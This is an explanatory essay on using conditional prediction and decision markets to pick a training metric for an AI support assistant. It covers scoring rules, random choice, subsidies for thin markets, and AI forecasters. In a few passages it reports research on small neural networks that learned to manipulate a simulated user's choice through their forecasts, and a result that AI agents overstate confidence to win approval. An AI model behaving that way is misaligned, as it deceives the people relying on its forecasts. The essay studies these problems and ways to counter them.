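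Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that if a payment scheme never rewards an expert for a bad recommendation, it can strictly reward honesty about only one feature of the recommendation's result, the expected value to the decision maker. All such schemes amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose each share pays the panel's score in cents, and the company offers one share at 50 cents, the next at 51 cents, and so on. An expert who expects a score of 70 from metric B and 66 from metric C will recommend B and buy every share up to a price of 70 cents, for an expected profit of $2.10. If she recommended C, she would stop at 66 cents and expect only $1.36. She therefore recommends the metric she considers best, and the company can infer her forecast from the shares she buys.

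The company gives up forecasts for the metrics it rejects and most of the detail about the one it adopts. If metric B is equally likely to produce a score of 95 or 45, its average is still 70, and no payment of this kind can strictly reward the expert for mentioning the risk. A company that cares about the risk has to include it in the value of a share beforehand. Decision makers often find it difficult to specify what they value, as Hudson objects, but a company that has chosen a panel score to settle its bets has already had to do this.

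Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that when there are several experts, nobody should be able to sell shares short, which means profiting when the project goes badly. Otherwise an expert could recommend a bad metric and bet against it. But short selling also rewards people for exposing problems. Under a ban, an engineer who knew of a loophole in a popular metric could profit only by getting the company to adopt a better one.

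### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's proposal uses at least two forecasters and does not require the company to put a value on each outcome. Each forecaster receives her own score minus the average score of the others, so whatever one gains, the others lose. For each option, the decision maker uses the most favourable forecast anyone has given, then chooses the option that looks best.

In the hospital example, suppose one forecaster again claims that extra care would raise the chance of death to 95 percent. If a rival reports the true figure of 20 percent, the hospital relies on the more favourable forecast and provides the care, and the rival's expected score is higher by 2 × 0.75², or 1.125 units. Neither forecaster gains from steering the hospital towards the more predictable option, because predictability raises both scores equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

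Hudson's proof generalises this. In an equilibrium, no forecaster can gain by changing only her own report, and zero-sum scoring gives everyone an expected score of zero. If false optimism led the decision maker to choose a poor option, at least one forecaster could earn more than zero by reporting honestly about it without changing the choice. If someone understated the best option, a rival could earn more than zero by reporting honestly about it and getting it chosen. Neither case is an equilibrium, so in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best option and the forecasts for it are honest. Forecasters gain nothing by either lying or being accurate about the rejected options.

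Hudson also proved that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum rules of this form can guarantee this result for every set of preferences the decision maker might have. Hiring two forecasters and paying each for accuracy would not work, because both would still prefer the more predictable option. The theorem does not cover selling shares, because those payments depend on how much the decision maker likes the outcome and so are not symmetric. Hudson takes the theorem to mean that AI systems are unlikely to acquire an incentive for honest conditional forecasts by accident.

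Hudson tested small neural networks in an artificial world with eight options and eight outcomes. The networks forecast the result of each option, and a simulated user with random preferences usually chose the option that looked best. The training method let the networks learn to exploit their influence over the choice. With ordinary scoring, the networks became better at forecasting the option the user chose. Their accuracy across all options rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and the user's results kept rising.

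A second experiment began with networks that had already learned to manipulate the user. Zero-sum scoring reduced the manipulation. The most effective version compared two slightly different forecasts from the same network, and it reduced manipulation faster and by more than retraining the network with no influence over the choice. These results support the theory, but the world was tiny, and Hudson had built the opportunity to manipulate into the training.

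The theory also assumes that all the forecasters have the same beliefs, which is a serious limitation for a market meant to combine what different people know. Suppose two engineers both forecast a panel score of 70 for metric B, but one forecasts 60 for metric C and the other forecasts 74. If both are honest but have incomplete evidence, C is the worse choice because its average is 67, yet the rule of trusting the more favourable forecast selects it. Hudson proved that averaging also works with exactly two forecasters, for most ordinary kinds of preferences, but only if they have the same beliefs. The method seems better suited to two copies of one AI model than to a company's engineers and users.

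Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, use similar competition to decide which outcomes people should forecast in the first place. In their example, a decision maker chooses between an old software system and a new one. Four outcomes are possible, with these values and probabilities:

| Outcome | Value | Chance with old system | Chance with new system |
|---|---|---|---|
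| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The old system is slightly better, with an expected value of 7.60 against 7.45 for the new one. But if the forecast combines minor and major failures into one category, and the decision maker assumes the two are equally likely, the expected values become 7.10 for the old system and 7.83 for the new one, so the new system looks better. Combining the two successful outcomes would not change the choice.

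Hudson and colleagues proved that no payment can reliably get a single expert to supply the simplest set of categories that is detailed enough. With two experts, one proposes categories and the other may split them further. If a split changes the decision, the second expert earns a bonus at the first one's expense. The first expert therefore does best by leaving out only distinctions that wouldn't change the decision. A company could use this to find out whether its traders should forecast only an average panel score or also another measure, such as the share of answers that are dangerously wrong.

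### Forecasting what the company already knows

The company could also pay traders without waiting for the outcome. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, suggest that the decision maker keep some of her evidence secret and have traders predict it. They call this evidence a "proxy", but unlike a proxy metric, it is used to pay forecasters and is not a target for training or regulation.

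Suppose the company runs a small pilot of each metric and keeps the results secret. Suppose also, as with the signals in Wang and Pfeiffer's simulation, that a pilot is favourable two thirds of the time if the metric would succeed and one third of the time if it would fail. Traders who think metric B has an 80 percent chance of success should then put the probability of a favourable pilot at 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 60 percent. From that forecast, the company can work out the traders' 80 percent estimate and update it with the pilot result. The chance of success rises to 89 percent if the pilot was favourable and falls to 67 percent if it wasn't.

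The company can pay the traders as soon as the market closes, whichever metric it adopts. No bets are void, so traders have no reason to lie to steer the choice. They also don't have to guess what adopting a metric would reveal, which removes the selection bias in conditional prices.

However, traders earn money only for what helps them predict the pilot. Someone who knew about a loophole that appears only under heavy training would have no reason to reveal it. Traders also have less incentive to correct the market when the pilot is only weakly informative. If the market is 30 percentage points off about a metric's chance of success, it is only 10 points off about the pilot. Under the quadratic rule, the reward for correcting the error is then one ninth as large, so the company would have to pay nine times as much per unit to compensate.

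The method also requires the company's evidence to be independent of the traders' evidence, except that both depend on the truth. If the company has no evidence of its own, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest giving one expert a share of the profits in return for her evidence and having the other experts predict it. Alternatively, the company can obtain evidence from two experts by comparing their answers over many similar tasks. Both variants fail if the experts who supply the evidence collude with those who predict it.

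Wang and Pfeiffer simulated the basic version with three learning programs and two options. After about 5 million rounds, the forecasts had stabilized and the decisions were as good as those of a statistical model with all the evidence. So the mechanism can combine scattered information, at least when every signal has the same simple form. But the programs had millions of rounds to learn what the forecasts meant, and a company that chooses a metric once would have to know this from the start. Wang and Pfeiffer leave tests with people to future work.

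### What the theorems leave out

Most of these results concern people who care only about the payments. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) notes that Othman and Sandholm assumed experts had no direct interest in the decision, and a stake in the outcome can lead experts to misreport even under a strictly proper rule. For example, *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves that an AI agent will overstate its confidence if it gains more from winning approval than it loses in accuracy.

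Chen and colleagues' theorem also covers only traders who think about one forecast at a time. Someone who can trade twice might first mislead the others and then profit by correcting their mistakes. This can also happen in ordinary prediction markets, where prices still eventually reflect everyone's information under certain conditions. Chen and colleagues show that the same is true of decision markets with full support, if evidence about one option tells traders nothing about the others. The company is unlikely to meet that condition, since anyone who knows that its engineering team is strong should raise the forecasts for all three metrics. What happens in such cases is an open question.

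Finally, the calculations assume that traders value a 1 percent chance of $100 the same as a certain dollar. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, says that people are often not indifferent to risk in this way. The assumption matters most when the company multiplies scores by 100. Suppose a trader with logarithmic utility thinks a contract priced at 60 cents is worth 70. If the company were certain to adopt the metric, her best stake would be 25 percent of her wealth. If the metric had a 1 percent chance of adoption and the contract paid $100 instead of $1, her best stake would be only 0.1 percent. Her expected profit would be about 250 times smaller, although a trader who was indifferent to risk would value the two contracts equally.

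## Choosing at random some of the time

The company can also remove selection bias by choosing a metric at random. The choice then carries no information about the company's engineers or pilot results, so the conditional and causal forecasts are the same. If the commuter tossed a coin every morning instead of checking the forecast, she would carry her umbrella on half of the wet days and half of the dry ones. It would rain on 20 percent of her umbrella days, the same as on all days.

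Hanson has suggested this since at least 2006. *Decision Selection Bias* quotes his article from that year, in which a decision maker promises to roll two dice and, if both show a one, to toss a coin to decide whether to change policy. The relevant prices are those conditional on both dice showing a one. This condition is easy to overlook, and without it the lottery has very little effect.

### When every bet on the chosen metric settles

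Suppose the company picks by lot a fraction e of the time but leaves the bets as they were, so that all bets on the adopted metric settle, whoever or whatever picked it. In the example with strong and weak teams, 70 percent of strong teams and 30 percent of weak ones adopt a metric that lowers the panel score by 2 points, and the conditional prices nevertheless favour it by 14. If a is the share of strong teams that adopt the metric, and a coin toss replaces a fraction e of the choices, the share becomes

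(1 − e)a + e/2.

With e at 5 percent, it falls only from 0.70 to 0.69, while the share of weak teams rises from 0.30 to 0.31. The gap between the prices is then 40 × (0.69 − 0.31) − 2, or about +13. In general, the gap is 16(1 − e) − 2, which is negative only when e is above 87.5 percent, and a company that chose at random that often would have little use for the prices.

Dividing payments by the chance of each choice, as Chen and colleagues do, can correct this in some cases. Dynomight applies the idea to Scott Alexander's suggestion of using a market to predict which banned commenters he would let back onto his site after reading their appeals. If he read only appeals priced above 25 cents, the prices would be too high, for the same reason as with a coin that the organiser flips only above a threshold. Dynomight proposes that he also read one in ten of the low-priced appeals and make the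 bets on those ten times as large.

The same remedy works for the two coins. If the organiser flips the leading coin 90 percent of the time and the other coin 10 percent of the time, coin B still trades at about 93 cents before the announcement with ordinary bets. If the organiser also multiplies bets on the flipped coin by 1/0.9 when it was leading and by 10 when it was not, a buyer of coin B at price x expects to gain 0.59(1 − x) − 0.41x. This is zero when x is 59 cents, which is the causal forecast.

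*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) used such weights with real money. The researchers gave 162 social scientists $50 each to bet on which of 41 published experiments would hold up if repeated. They promised to repeat the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the 17 in between. Each experiment in the middle group had a 2/17 chance of being repeated, so bets on it paid 8.5 times as much.

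The weights are correct only if they use the probability of each choice given everything that influenced it. The exchange can calculate that probability when the choice depends only on prices and a lottery. When managers also use their own judgement, the chance of adoption is 69 percent for a strong team and 31 percent for a weak one, so the calculation would require knowing whether the team is strong or weak.

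### When only the random choices settle

The alternative is to settle bets only when the decision is made at random, and to void the rest. In Dynomight's 2022 version, the decision maker rolls a 20-sided die. On a roll of 1 to 19, traders get their money back and the decision maker chooses however he likes, including by following the prices. On a 20, he tosses a coin to choose between the options, and the bets on the chosen option settle. A 2025 proposal would settle bets on only one decision in 1,000.

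A trader now has money at stake only when the choice is made at random, so she can ignore what the managers might know. After a roll of 20, strong and weak teams are equally likely to adopt the metric. The "adopt" contract is worth 0.5 × 78 + 0.5 × 38 = 58, and the "reject" contract is worth 60. The difference of −2 is the causal effect. Coin B is worth 59 cents even if the announcement is certain to come before the choice.

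This design also helps when a trader has private information. Without it, a trader who alone knew that the team was strong had reason to buy only the contract she expected to settle, which could put a harmful metric ahead. When the choice is random, the two contracts are equally likely to settle, and her information adds 20 points to the value of each. She therefore gains equally from buying either, and the gap between them stays at 2 points.

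Unlike in an ordinary conditional market, the few bets that settle are also a fair test of the prices. If prices are accurate for random choices, they are accurate about the effects of those choices. But the record would grow slowly. A company that made 50 such decisions a year and rolled a 20-sided die for each would add two or three results a year.

### Whether acting on the prices brings the bias back

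Dynomight's design works even if everyone knows that the company will follow the higher price on any roll from 1 to 19. Traders get refunds on all those rolls, so nobody can profit by predicting what the company will do on them. The design therefore avoids an objection from some critics of futarchy, who argue that if managers respond to prices in any predictable way, traders will allow for it, and prices will again forecast what happens when managers adopt a metric. That objection is sound when all bets on the chosen metric settle.

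The objection succeeds when prices affect the outcome other than through the choice itself. Suppose it takes months to set up data collection for a metric, and the company starts early on whichever metric has the highest price. With preparation, metric B leads to a panel score of 70 and metric C to 66. Without preparation, each score is 10 points lower. If B is ahead, traders will price B at 70 and C at 56. If C is ahead, they will price C at 66 and B at 60, and the company will keep choosing the worse metric. Both sets of prices are accurate forecasts of the scores that would follow a random choice. The company could prevent this by preparing for every candidate, or for none until it has rolled the die.

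Staff might also put less effort into a metric they know was chosen by lottery, and the price would then forecast the results of a half-hearted adoption. And someone who wants a particular metric to win can push up its price with money she will almost always get back.

### What the random choices cost

Dynomight writes in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that there are several ways to get causal prices, but all have drawbacks. Hanson acknowledges a drawback of random choice in *Futarchy Details*, where he writes that settling trades on a random pick, perhaps 1 percent of the time, clearly answers the doubts about causation, but that random decisions are far from optimal.

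For the company's three metrics, the loss from choosing at random looks small. With the invented panel scores of 61, 70 and 66, a random pick averages 65.7, or 4.3 points below the best. If the company picks at random one time in 20, it loses about 0.2 points per decision on average. This average is the wrong guide if one option could do serious harm. Dynomight, for example, hopes that NATO will never decide on a no-fly zone at random. A company can exclude such an option from the random choice or give it a smaller chance, as long as the chances don't depend on the prices. It also has to control who adds options, because a supporter who enters two near-identical versions of a metric raises the chance that one of them is picked.

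Choosing at random less often reduces this loss but requires larger rewards when bets settle. Suppose the company wants to spend an average of $10,000 per decision on rewarding good forecasts. If bets settle in only one of every 1,000 decisions, it must promise to pay out $10 million when they do, since few people will spend an hour on research for a 0.1 percent chance at a share of $10,000.

| Share of decisions that settle | Average loss in panel score | Subsidy promised | Chance that a trader who bets on 50 decisions never sees one settle |
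|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 points | $200,000 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.04 points | $1 million | 61% |
| 0.1% | 0.004 points | $10 million | 95% |

### Who puts up the $10 million

Supporters of rare draws reply that the company could buy insurance. An insurer would charge slightly more than $10,000 and pay the $10 million if the market settled. One suggested price is $10,010, which seems too low if each client makes its own draw. An insurer with a million clients would expect 1,000 claims, with a standard deviation of about 32 claims, or $316 million. The extra $10 per client would total only $10 million, so the insurer would lose money almost half the time. Charging around $640 above the $10,000 would protect it in all but two or three rounds in a hundred, and would still be affordable.

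A shared draw removes this risk. If 1,000 decision makers each contribute $10,000 and an exchange picks exactly one of their markets to settle, the pool always makes a single $10 million payout. Dynomight proposes a similar scheme for funding science. A funder collects 100 proposals for expensive randomised trials, opens a market on the result of each, funds five at random and refunds the bets on the other 95. It then uses the prices in those 95 markets to pick ten more trials. A single AI developer is unlikely to have 1,000 comparable decisions, but it might have 20 or 50.

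Traders have a separate problem, which a larger subsidy doesn't solve. Suppose a trader pays 60 cents for a contract that she thinks is worth 70, and it has one chance in 1,000 of settling. Her expected profit is 0.01 cents. If the exchange holds her money for a week before the draw, she gives up 0.046 cents in interest at 4 percent a year. A larger subsidy lets her buy more contracts, but her expected profit and lost interest grow in proportion, so she would still earn more by leaving the money in the bank.

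A shared draw also helps here because only one of the 1,000 markets can settle, so an exchange can let a trader use the same 60 cents to back a bet in every one. If she had an equally good bet in each market, she would expect to make 10 cents in total, the same as from one ordinary bet. But few people know enough about 1,000 different decisions to do this.

Lottery collateral is a proposal for traders who know about only one market. A provider sells claims that pay $1 if a particular market settles and nothing otherwise. If the chance of settling is one in 1,000, a fair price is a tenth of a cent. The trader spends 0.06 cents on claims that would pay 60 cents and gives them to the exchange in place of cash. Her expected profit of 0.01 cents is now a sixth of what she has paid, the same ratio as for an ordinary bet. The provider needs little capital of its own if the markets share a draw,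 because it can sell one claim on each of the 1,000 markets, collect $1 and owe exactly $1. It also doesn't have the usual insurer's worry that customers know more about the risk than it does, because the draw is public and nobody can influence it. Letting traders bet on credit would free their money as well, but some of them would not pay when they lost.

In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer had already found the same structure in their non-refundable contracts. Each contract is equivalent to an ordinary decision-market bet plus a lottery ticket. The ticket costs an amount I and pays I/d if the company chooses a given option, which had probability d, so its average gain is zero. The outside insurers they propose would take the other side of these tickets, probably for a fee. The company could then use smaller probabilities and still know its largest possible loss.

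So the problem of locked capital seems solvable at a modest price. Variance is harder. With lottery collateral, a trader loses her whole stake 999 times in 1,000, and someone who bets on 50 decisions a year has a 61 percent chance of going ten years without a payment. Firms that trade in thousands of markets can tolerate this, but the engineers who know the most about a metric probably can't. For a company with a few dozen decisions a year, settling one in 20 looks more practical than settling one in 1,000. It would have to promise a subsidy 20 times what it expects to spend, and regular traders would usually be paid at some point.

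### Rejecting changes at random

Hanson suggests instead that a futarchy randomly reject about 5 percent of the changes it would otherwise accept. He argues that you usually lose much less by cancelling a change you were about to make than by making one you had decided against. He says this should give good estimates of what happens without a change, but that estimates of what happens with one could still be biased.

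A reader of Hanson's post asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the random rejection. The example with the teams suggests they would. If the company randomly rejects 5 percent of the changes it would otherwise accept, and all "reject" bets settle, most rejections still come from weak teams. The "reject" price therefore rises only from 52 to 52.8, while the causal forecast is 60. Hanson's version works as he describes when the company would otherwise almost certainly accept, because nearly all rejections are then random.

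If "reject" bets settle only on random rejections, their price rises to 68. This is above 60 because the company had accepted all of these changes before the lottery stopped them, and 70 percent of companies that accept have strong teams. The "adopt" price of 66 is too high for the same reason, so the difference between the two prices is −2, which is correct. The comparison is fair for changes the company would accept.

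It can't reveal good changes that the company would turn down; only the more expensive kind of lottery could. Also, if the company sees the −2 and rejects the change, the condition for both bets isn't met, so the traders who found the harm earn nothing. A company choosing its first metric has no existing arrangement to keep, so none of its options counts as "no change".

### Causal prices without a lottery

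Some choices are almost random already. Hanson has suggested election markets that settle only if the vote is very close, when small accidents probably decided the winner. A company could similarly settle bets only when its committee split five to four over a metric. The company would not have to make deliberately bad decisions, but a close vote can have effects of its own. Dynomight gives the example of a candidate who disputes narrow defeats, so that a rival's narrow win leads to riots that a clear win would have avoided. A metric that nearly half the committee opposed might likewise get less support than one chosen unanimously.

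In *Mantic Monday* (2026), Scott Alexander proposes adding secondary markets on what the conditional prices will be the day before the decision. In his example, there is a 25 percent chance that someone strikes oil before an election. Without oil, the economy would grow 5 percent under the Democrats and 2 percent under the Republicans. With oil, it would grow 10 and 7 percent, so the Democrats' advantage is 3 points either way. But oil would raise the Republicans' chance of winning from 50 to 90 percent. Today's conditional prices would therefore be about 5.3 percent for the Democrats and 3.9 percent for the Republicans, a difference of only 1.4 points. By the day before the election, everyone will know whether someone has struck oil, and the prices will be 3 points apart in either case. The secondary markets would price them today at 6.25 and 3.25 percent on average, which gives the correct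 difference.

The method would also price coin B at 59 cents if the announcement came before that last day. It would not help with the strong and weak teams if traders still didn't know which kind the company had, because the secondary markets would correctly forecast later prices of 66 and 52. Alexander accepts that information that stays hidden until the decision can leave some bias. His secondary bets also settle partly on the price of a contract that is about to be void, and traders have little reason to correct that price.

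## Markets with few traders

A market is thin when it has so few informed traders, or so little money, that errors in its price persist, however carefully the contract is written. A market about metrics will probably be thin. Perhaps a dozen engineers and researchers know enough about how the support assistant responds to training to compare the three metrics. Outsiders could do so only if the company published its training data and pilot results. Traders' money is also tied up until the panel reports, and most of the markets end void. Each extra metric adds to what the same dozen people have to study and makes any given bet less likely to settle.

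In the extreme case, one engineer knows of a loophole in metric B and her colleagues know that they know nothing about it. An ordinary exchange can't acquire her information because nobody has a reason to bet against her (Hanson, 2003, *Combinatorial Information Market Design*). More generally, economists have proved that rational people who have already insured themselves against their risks should not bet against one another, since one can gain only what another loses. Real markets depend on people who enjoy betting, want to show off what they know, or overestimate how much they know.

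Such people are easier to find for some subjects than for others. Mahrous (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, tried to predict the trading volume of 802,863 markets on the exchange Polymarket, using only what was public when they opened. A market's topic explained an additional 29 percentage points of the variation in log volume, while its wording and settlement rules together added less than 3. Careful drafting is therefore unlikely to attract many traders to a market about customer support.

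### A trader who never refuses a bet

The company can instead pay for someone to bet against. Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule does this with a computer program that always offers to trade and raises the price of a contract as people buy it. If the program has sold q₁ contracts on the first outcome, q₂ on the second, and so on up to qₙ, the traders' total payments have followed the cost function

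C = b ln(exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b)).

A trader pays the amount by which her purchase raises C. The current price of outcome i is exp(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum inside the logarithm, so the prices always add up to $1. The company chooses b, which determines how many contracts people must buy to move the price by a given amount.

Suppose b is $100 and there are two contracts, one that pays if the panel finds the assistant helpful and one that pays if it doesn't. Both start at 50 cents. A trader who thinks the first contract has a 60 percent chance of paying buys it until its price reaches 60 cents. She gets about 41 contracts for $22.31. If her estimate is right, they will pay $24.33 on average, so she expects to earn about $2.

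The company can lose at most b ln 2 dollars, or $69 in this example. Its loss approaches this limit if traders become certain of the right outcome and buy a very large number q of contracts, because they pay about q − b ln 2 dollars and collect q. With n outcomes that start at equal prices, the limit is b ln n.

The logarithmic version also suits conditional bets. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, proved that it is the only rule of this type under which a bet on A given B never changes the price of B. For example, a bet that the panel will like an assistant trained on user ratings does not change the market's estimate of whether the company will adopt user ratings. One program can also cover every combination of several events without raising the maximum expected subsidy, although calculating the prices may become very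 slow. Adding questions this way does not add traders who know the answers.

### What a day of research costs

An expected profit of $2 is too small to pay for any research. If the company is equally likely to adopt each of the three metrics, the bet has only a one-in-three chance of settling, which reduces the expected profit to 67 cents. An error of 10 points could stay in the price for months, and anyone with $22 could have caused it.

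Suppose an engineer wants $1,000 for a day's study that would reveal that a price of 50 cents is off by 10 points. The reward is proportional to b, so the company needs a b of about $149,000 to make the study worthwhile. The table gives the same calculation for smaller and larger errors.

| Error in the price | b needed | Most the company can lose | Money the trader must put up |
|---|---|---|---|
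| 5 points | $599,000 | $415,000 | $63,000 |
| 10 points | $149,000 | $103,000 | $33,000 |
| 20 points | $36,000 | $25,000 | $19,000 |

Halving the error roughly quadruples the subsidy. The same figures apply if the contract pays the panel's score as a fraction of a dollar. The company's hypothetical scores of 61, 70 and 66 are only 4 to 9 points apart, so the company would have to pay for the expensive corrections in the first two rows to rank such metrics reliably.

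The company needs to set aside the maximum loss once, not three times, because two of the three markets will be void. It will also usually pay much less. If traders find and correct a 10-point error in every market, the average payment is $3,000. (The subsidies rise further if the company settles bets only on rare random choices.)

The trade looks worse to the engineer, who has to put up $33,000 for an expected profit of $1,000. If the company adopts the metric, she has a 40 percent chance of losing the whole stake. With only $1,000 to bet, she would move the price by a third of a point and expect to earn $65. Even if all twelve experts bet $1,000 each on the same side, they would move the price by only 4 points. The company could lend them more, but people who can't lose their own money have a reason to gamble. The $1,000 expected profit is also the total reward for correcting the error,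 so if three engineers each spend a day on it, whoever trades first collects most of the money.

If the liquidity parameter b is small, people with little money can move the price, but they earn almost nothing for doing so. A larger b increases the possible reward but also the money needed to move the price. The company must choose b before it knows how many people will trade. *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (2025) describes an automated market that charges a fee and makes the price harder to move as trading grows, but concludes that the design needs more work to justify its use.

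### Whether more money makes prices better

Most real markets are small. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found a median of 47 trades across 210,608 markets on Kalshi. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared large and small markets using forecasts of the 2024 American elections. They scored the forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 or 0), so lower is better. In the national race, where people traded more than $250 million of contracts on Kalshi, that exchange and three other markets without low betting limits scored between 0.166 and 0.185, while the poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

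Kalshi also ran markets on 24 districts of the House of Representatives, which together drew less than $250,000. Their forecasts scored 0.241, against 0.192 for the model from the polling site FiveThirtyEight, where lower is better. Guessing 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. Anyone who believed the model could have profited by trading against the market prices, but too few people did so to correct them. The short trading period may also have contributed, since the markets opened only six days before the election.

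Other evidence is mixed on whether more trading makes markets more accurate. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports an analysis by Clinton and Huang of over 2,500 markets from the 2024 election cycle. Polymarket, which had the highest volume, was right 67 percent of the time and Kalshi 78 percent. Both were less accurate than PredictIt, a small exchange that limits each trader to $850 per contract. The exchanges offered different questions, so the percentages may partly reflect how hard the questions were. When Crane and Strumpf compared forecasts of the same national race, PredictIt scored 0.219, worse than the larger markets.

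Thin markets usually have a wide spread, which is the difference between the best offers to buy and to sell. Yet the *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) found lower forecast errors where spreads were wider, across 1,019 markets. It attributes this to selection, because the busiest markets also attract many people who trade on sentiment. A subsidy targets informed traders better than general popularity does, since it pays only those who move the price towards the truth.

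Le also found that prices more than a month before settlement tend to be too close to 50 cents. The effect was strongest in politics, where a price of 70 cents a week before the end corresponded to a chance of about 83 percent. The company's markets would run for much longer than a month. If this error affected all three markets equally, the company would underestimate the differences between the metrics but still rank them correctly, whereas random errors that differ between markets could change the ranking.

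### Why the winning price is usually too high

Suppose ten metrics would all lead to a panel score of 66, and each market price is off by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the ten prices will be 73.7 on average, or 7.7 points too high, because the company is choosing the metric with the largest upward error. With three metrics, the highest price will be 4.2 points too high on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog.

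If all the metrics are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the company picks, but the inflated price could still persuade it to replace an existing metric that works just as well. Differences between the metrics reduce the overstatement, as new simulations in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) confirmed, but the company can then pick the wrong one. With true scores of 61, 70 and 66 and the same errors, the best metric has the highest price 68 percent of the time. The company would get 68.4 points on average, compared with 65.7 from a random pick and 70 from perfect prices. Thin markets are therefore still useful here, provided the errors are independent and no larger than this.

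The company can correct the overstatement by shrinking each price towards the average. As with noisy user ratings, the best estimate is the average plus a fraction T/(T + E) of the price's difference from it, where T is the variance of plausible metrics' true scores and E is the variance of the price errors. Suppose the average is 62 and T is 16. A price of 72 from a thin market with a standard error of 5 points becomes 65.9. A price of 70 from a busier market with a standard error of 2 points becomes 68.4, so the company should prefer the second metric despite its lower price. If all the markets are equally thin, shrinking lowers the winning estimate but doesn't change the ranking.

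To apply this, the company needs to know how large the errors are. It can get a rough idea from the prices, because their variance should be about T + E. If ten prices have a standard deviation of 5 points and the company thinks the errors are about that large, the prices give no evidence that the metrics differ.

A simpler rule would let the company replace its current metric only if a rival's price were higher by some minimum gap. Hanson's rule for dismissing a chief executive similarly requires one price to be *clearly* higher. But with errors of 5 points, the prices of two equally good metrics will differ by more than 10 points 16 percent of the time. Reducing that to 5 percent requires a gap of about 14 points, which is probably larger than the difference between most sensible metrics. The rule makes sense when switching takes a lot of money or work. A company without a current metric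 should still choose the one with the highest estimate.

Opening fewer markets also helps. With ten equally likely candidates, a bet has one chance in ten of settling, and the company must risk losing up to $344,000 to offer the $1,000 reward for correcting a 10-point error. Reducing the list to three lowers that to $103,000 and lets the dozen experts study each metric more closely. The company can make the shortlist with a survey or small trials, but it should not reuse those scores as fresh evidence, because shortlisting also favors metrics that scored well by luck.

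Traders will correct some of the overstatement. They have the most reason to study the leading metric, because bets on it will probably settle. An error that makes a good metric look bad is likely to last longer, because traders profit from correcting it only if the correction is large enough to change which metric is chosen.

### AI systems as traders

The subsidy is so large mainly because a day of an expert's time is expensive. If an AI system could find the same 10-point error for $10, the company would need a b of only $1,490 and could lose at most about $1,030. The AI system could trade with $330, and it could study every metric on the list.

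AI systems have become good enough at general forecasting to make this plausible. Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs tournaments that compare AI systems with ten professional forecasters. In summer 2026, a team of the ten best AI systems scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, a difference far too small to be statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system.

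ForecastBench, another test, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, but the institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

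The company would use AI traders to improve prices, so comparing forecasters with prices matters more. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms. Forecasters see an earlier market price before they answer these questions. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. On a scale where always answering 50 percent scores 50, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9.

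The baseline models lack the tools of the best systems, so the 51.5 figure understates what AI can do. But a new market about metrics would have no informed price to copy, so a system that relies on copying one would add little. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports one founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Reports of large profits come from winners, and nobody knows how many similar systems lost money.

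Accuracy doesn't guarantee profit on the large exchanges, where people trade by accepting one another's offers. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) cites a leaderboard on which every AI trader lost money, even though several forecast better than the market. The paper derives a betting strategy that turns better accuracy into an expected profit if there is enough money to trade against, and reports encouraging results from a month of real trading on Kalshi.

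With Hanson's automated trader, an AI system that moves the price to its own forecast profits on average exactly when its forecast is better than the old price. An overconfident system can therefore lose money even if it moves the price in the right direction. Suppose the price is 50 cents, the true chance is 60 percent and the system's forecast is 90 percent. On an exchange with plenty of contracts for sale at 50 cents, the system would gain 10 cents per contract on average. If it moved the price in Hanson's market to 90 cents, with the liquidity parameter b set to $100, it would lose $29 on average.

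AI has a weaker record on conditional questions and on questions about AI progress, and questions about metrics involve both. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, and a new test was under way. Forecasters also tend to underestimate AI progress. Alexander gives the example of leading human and AI forecasters who, in the summer of 2026, gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year.

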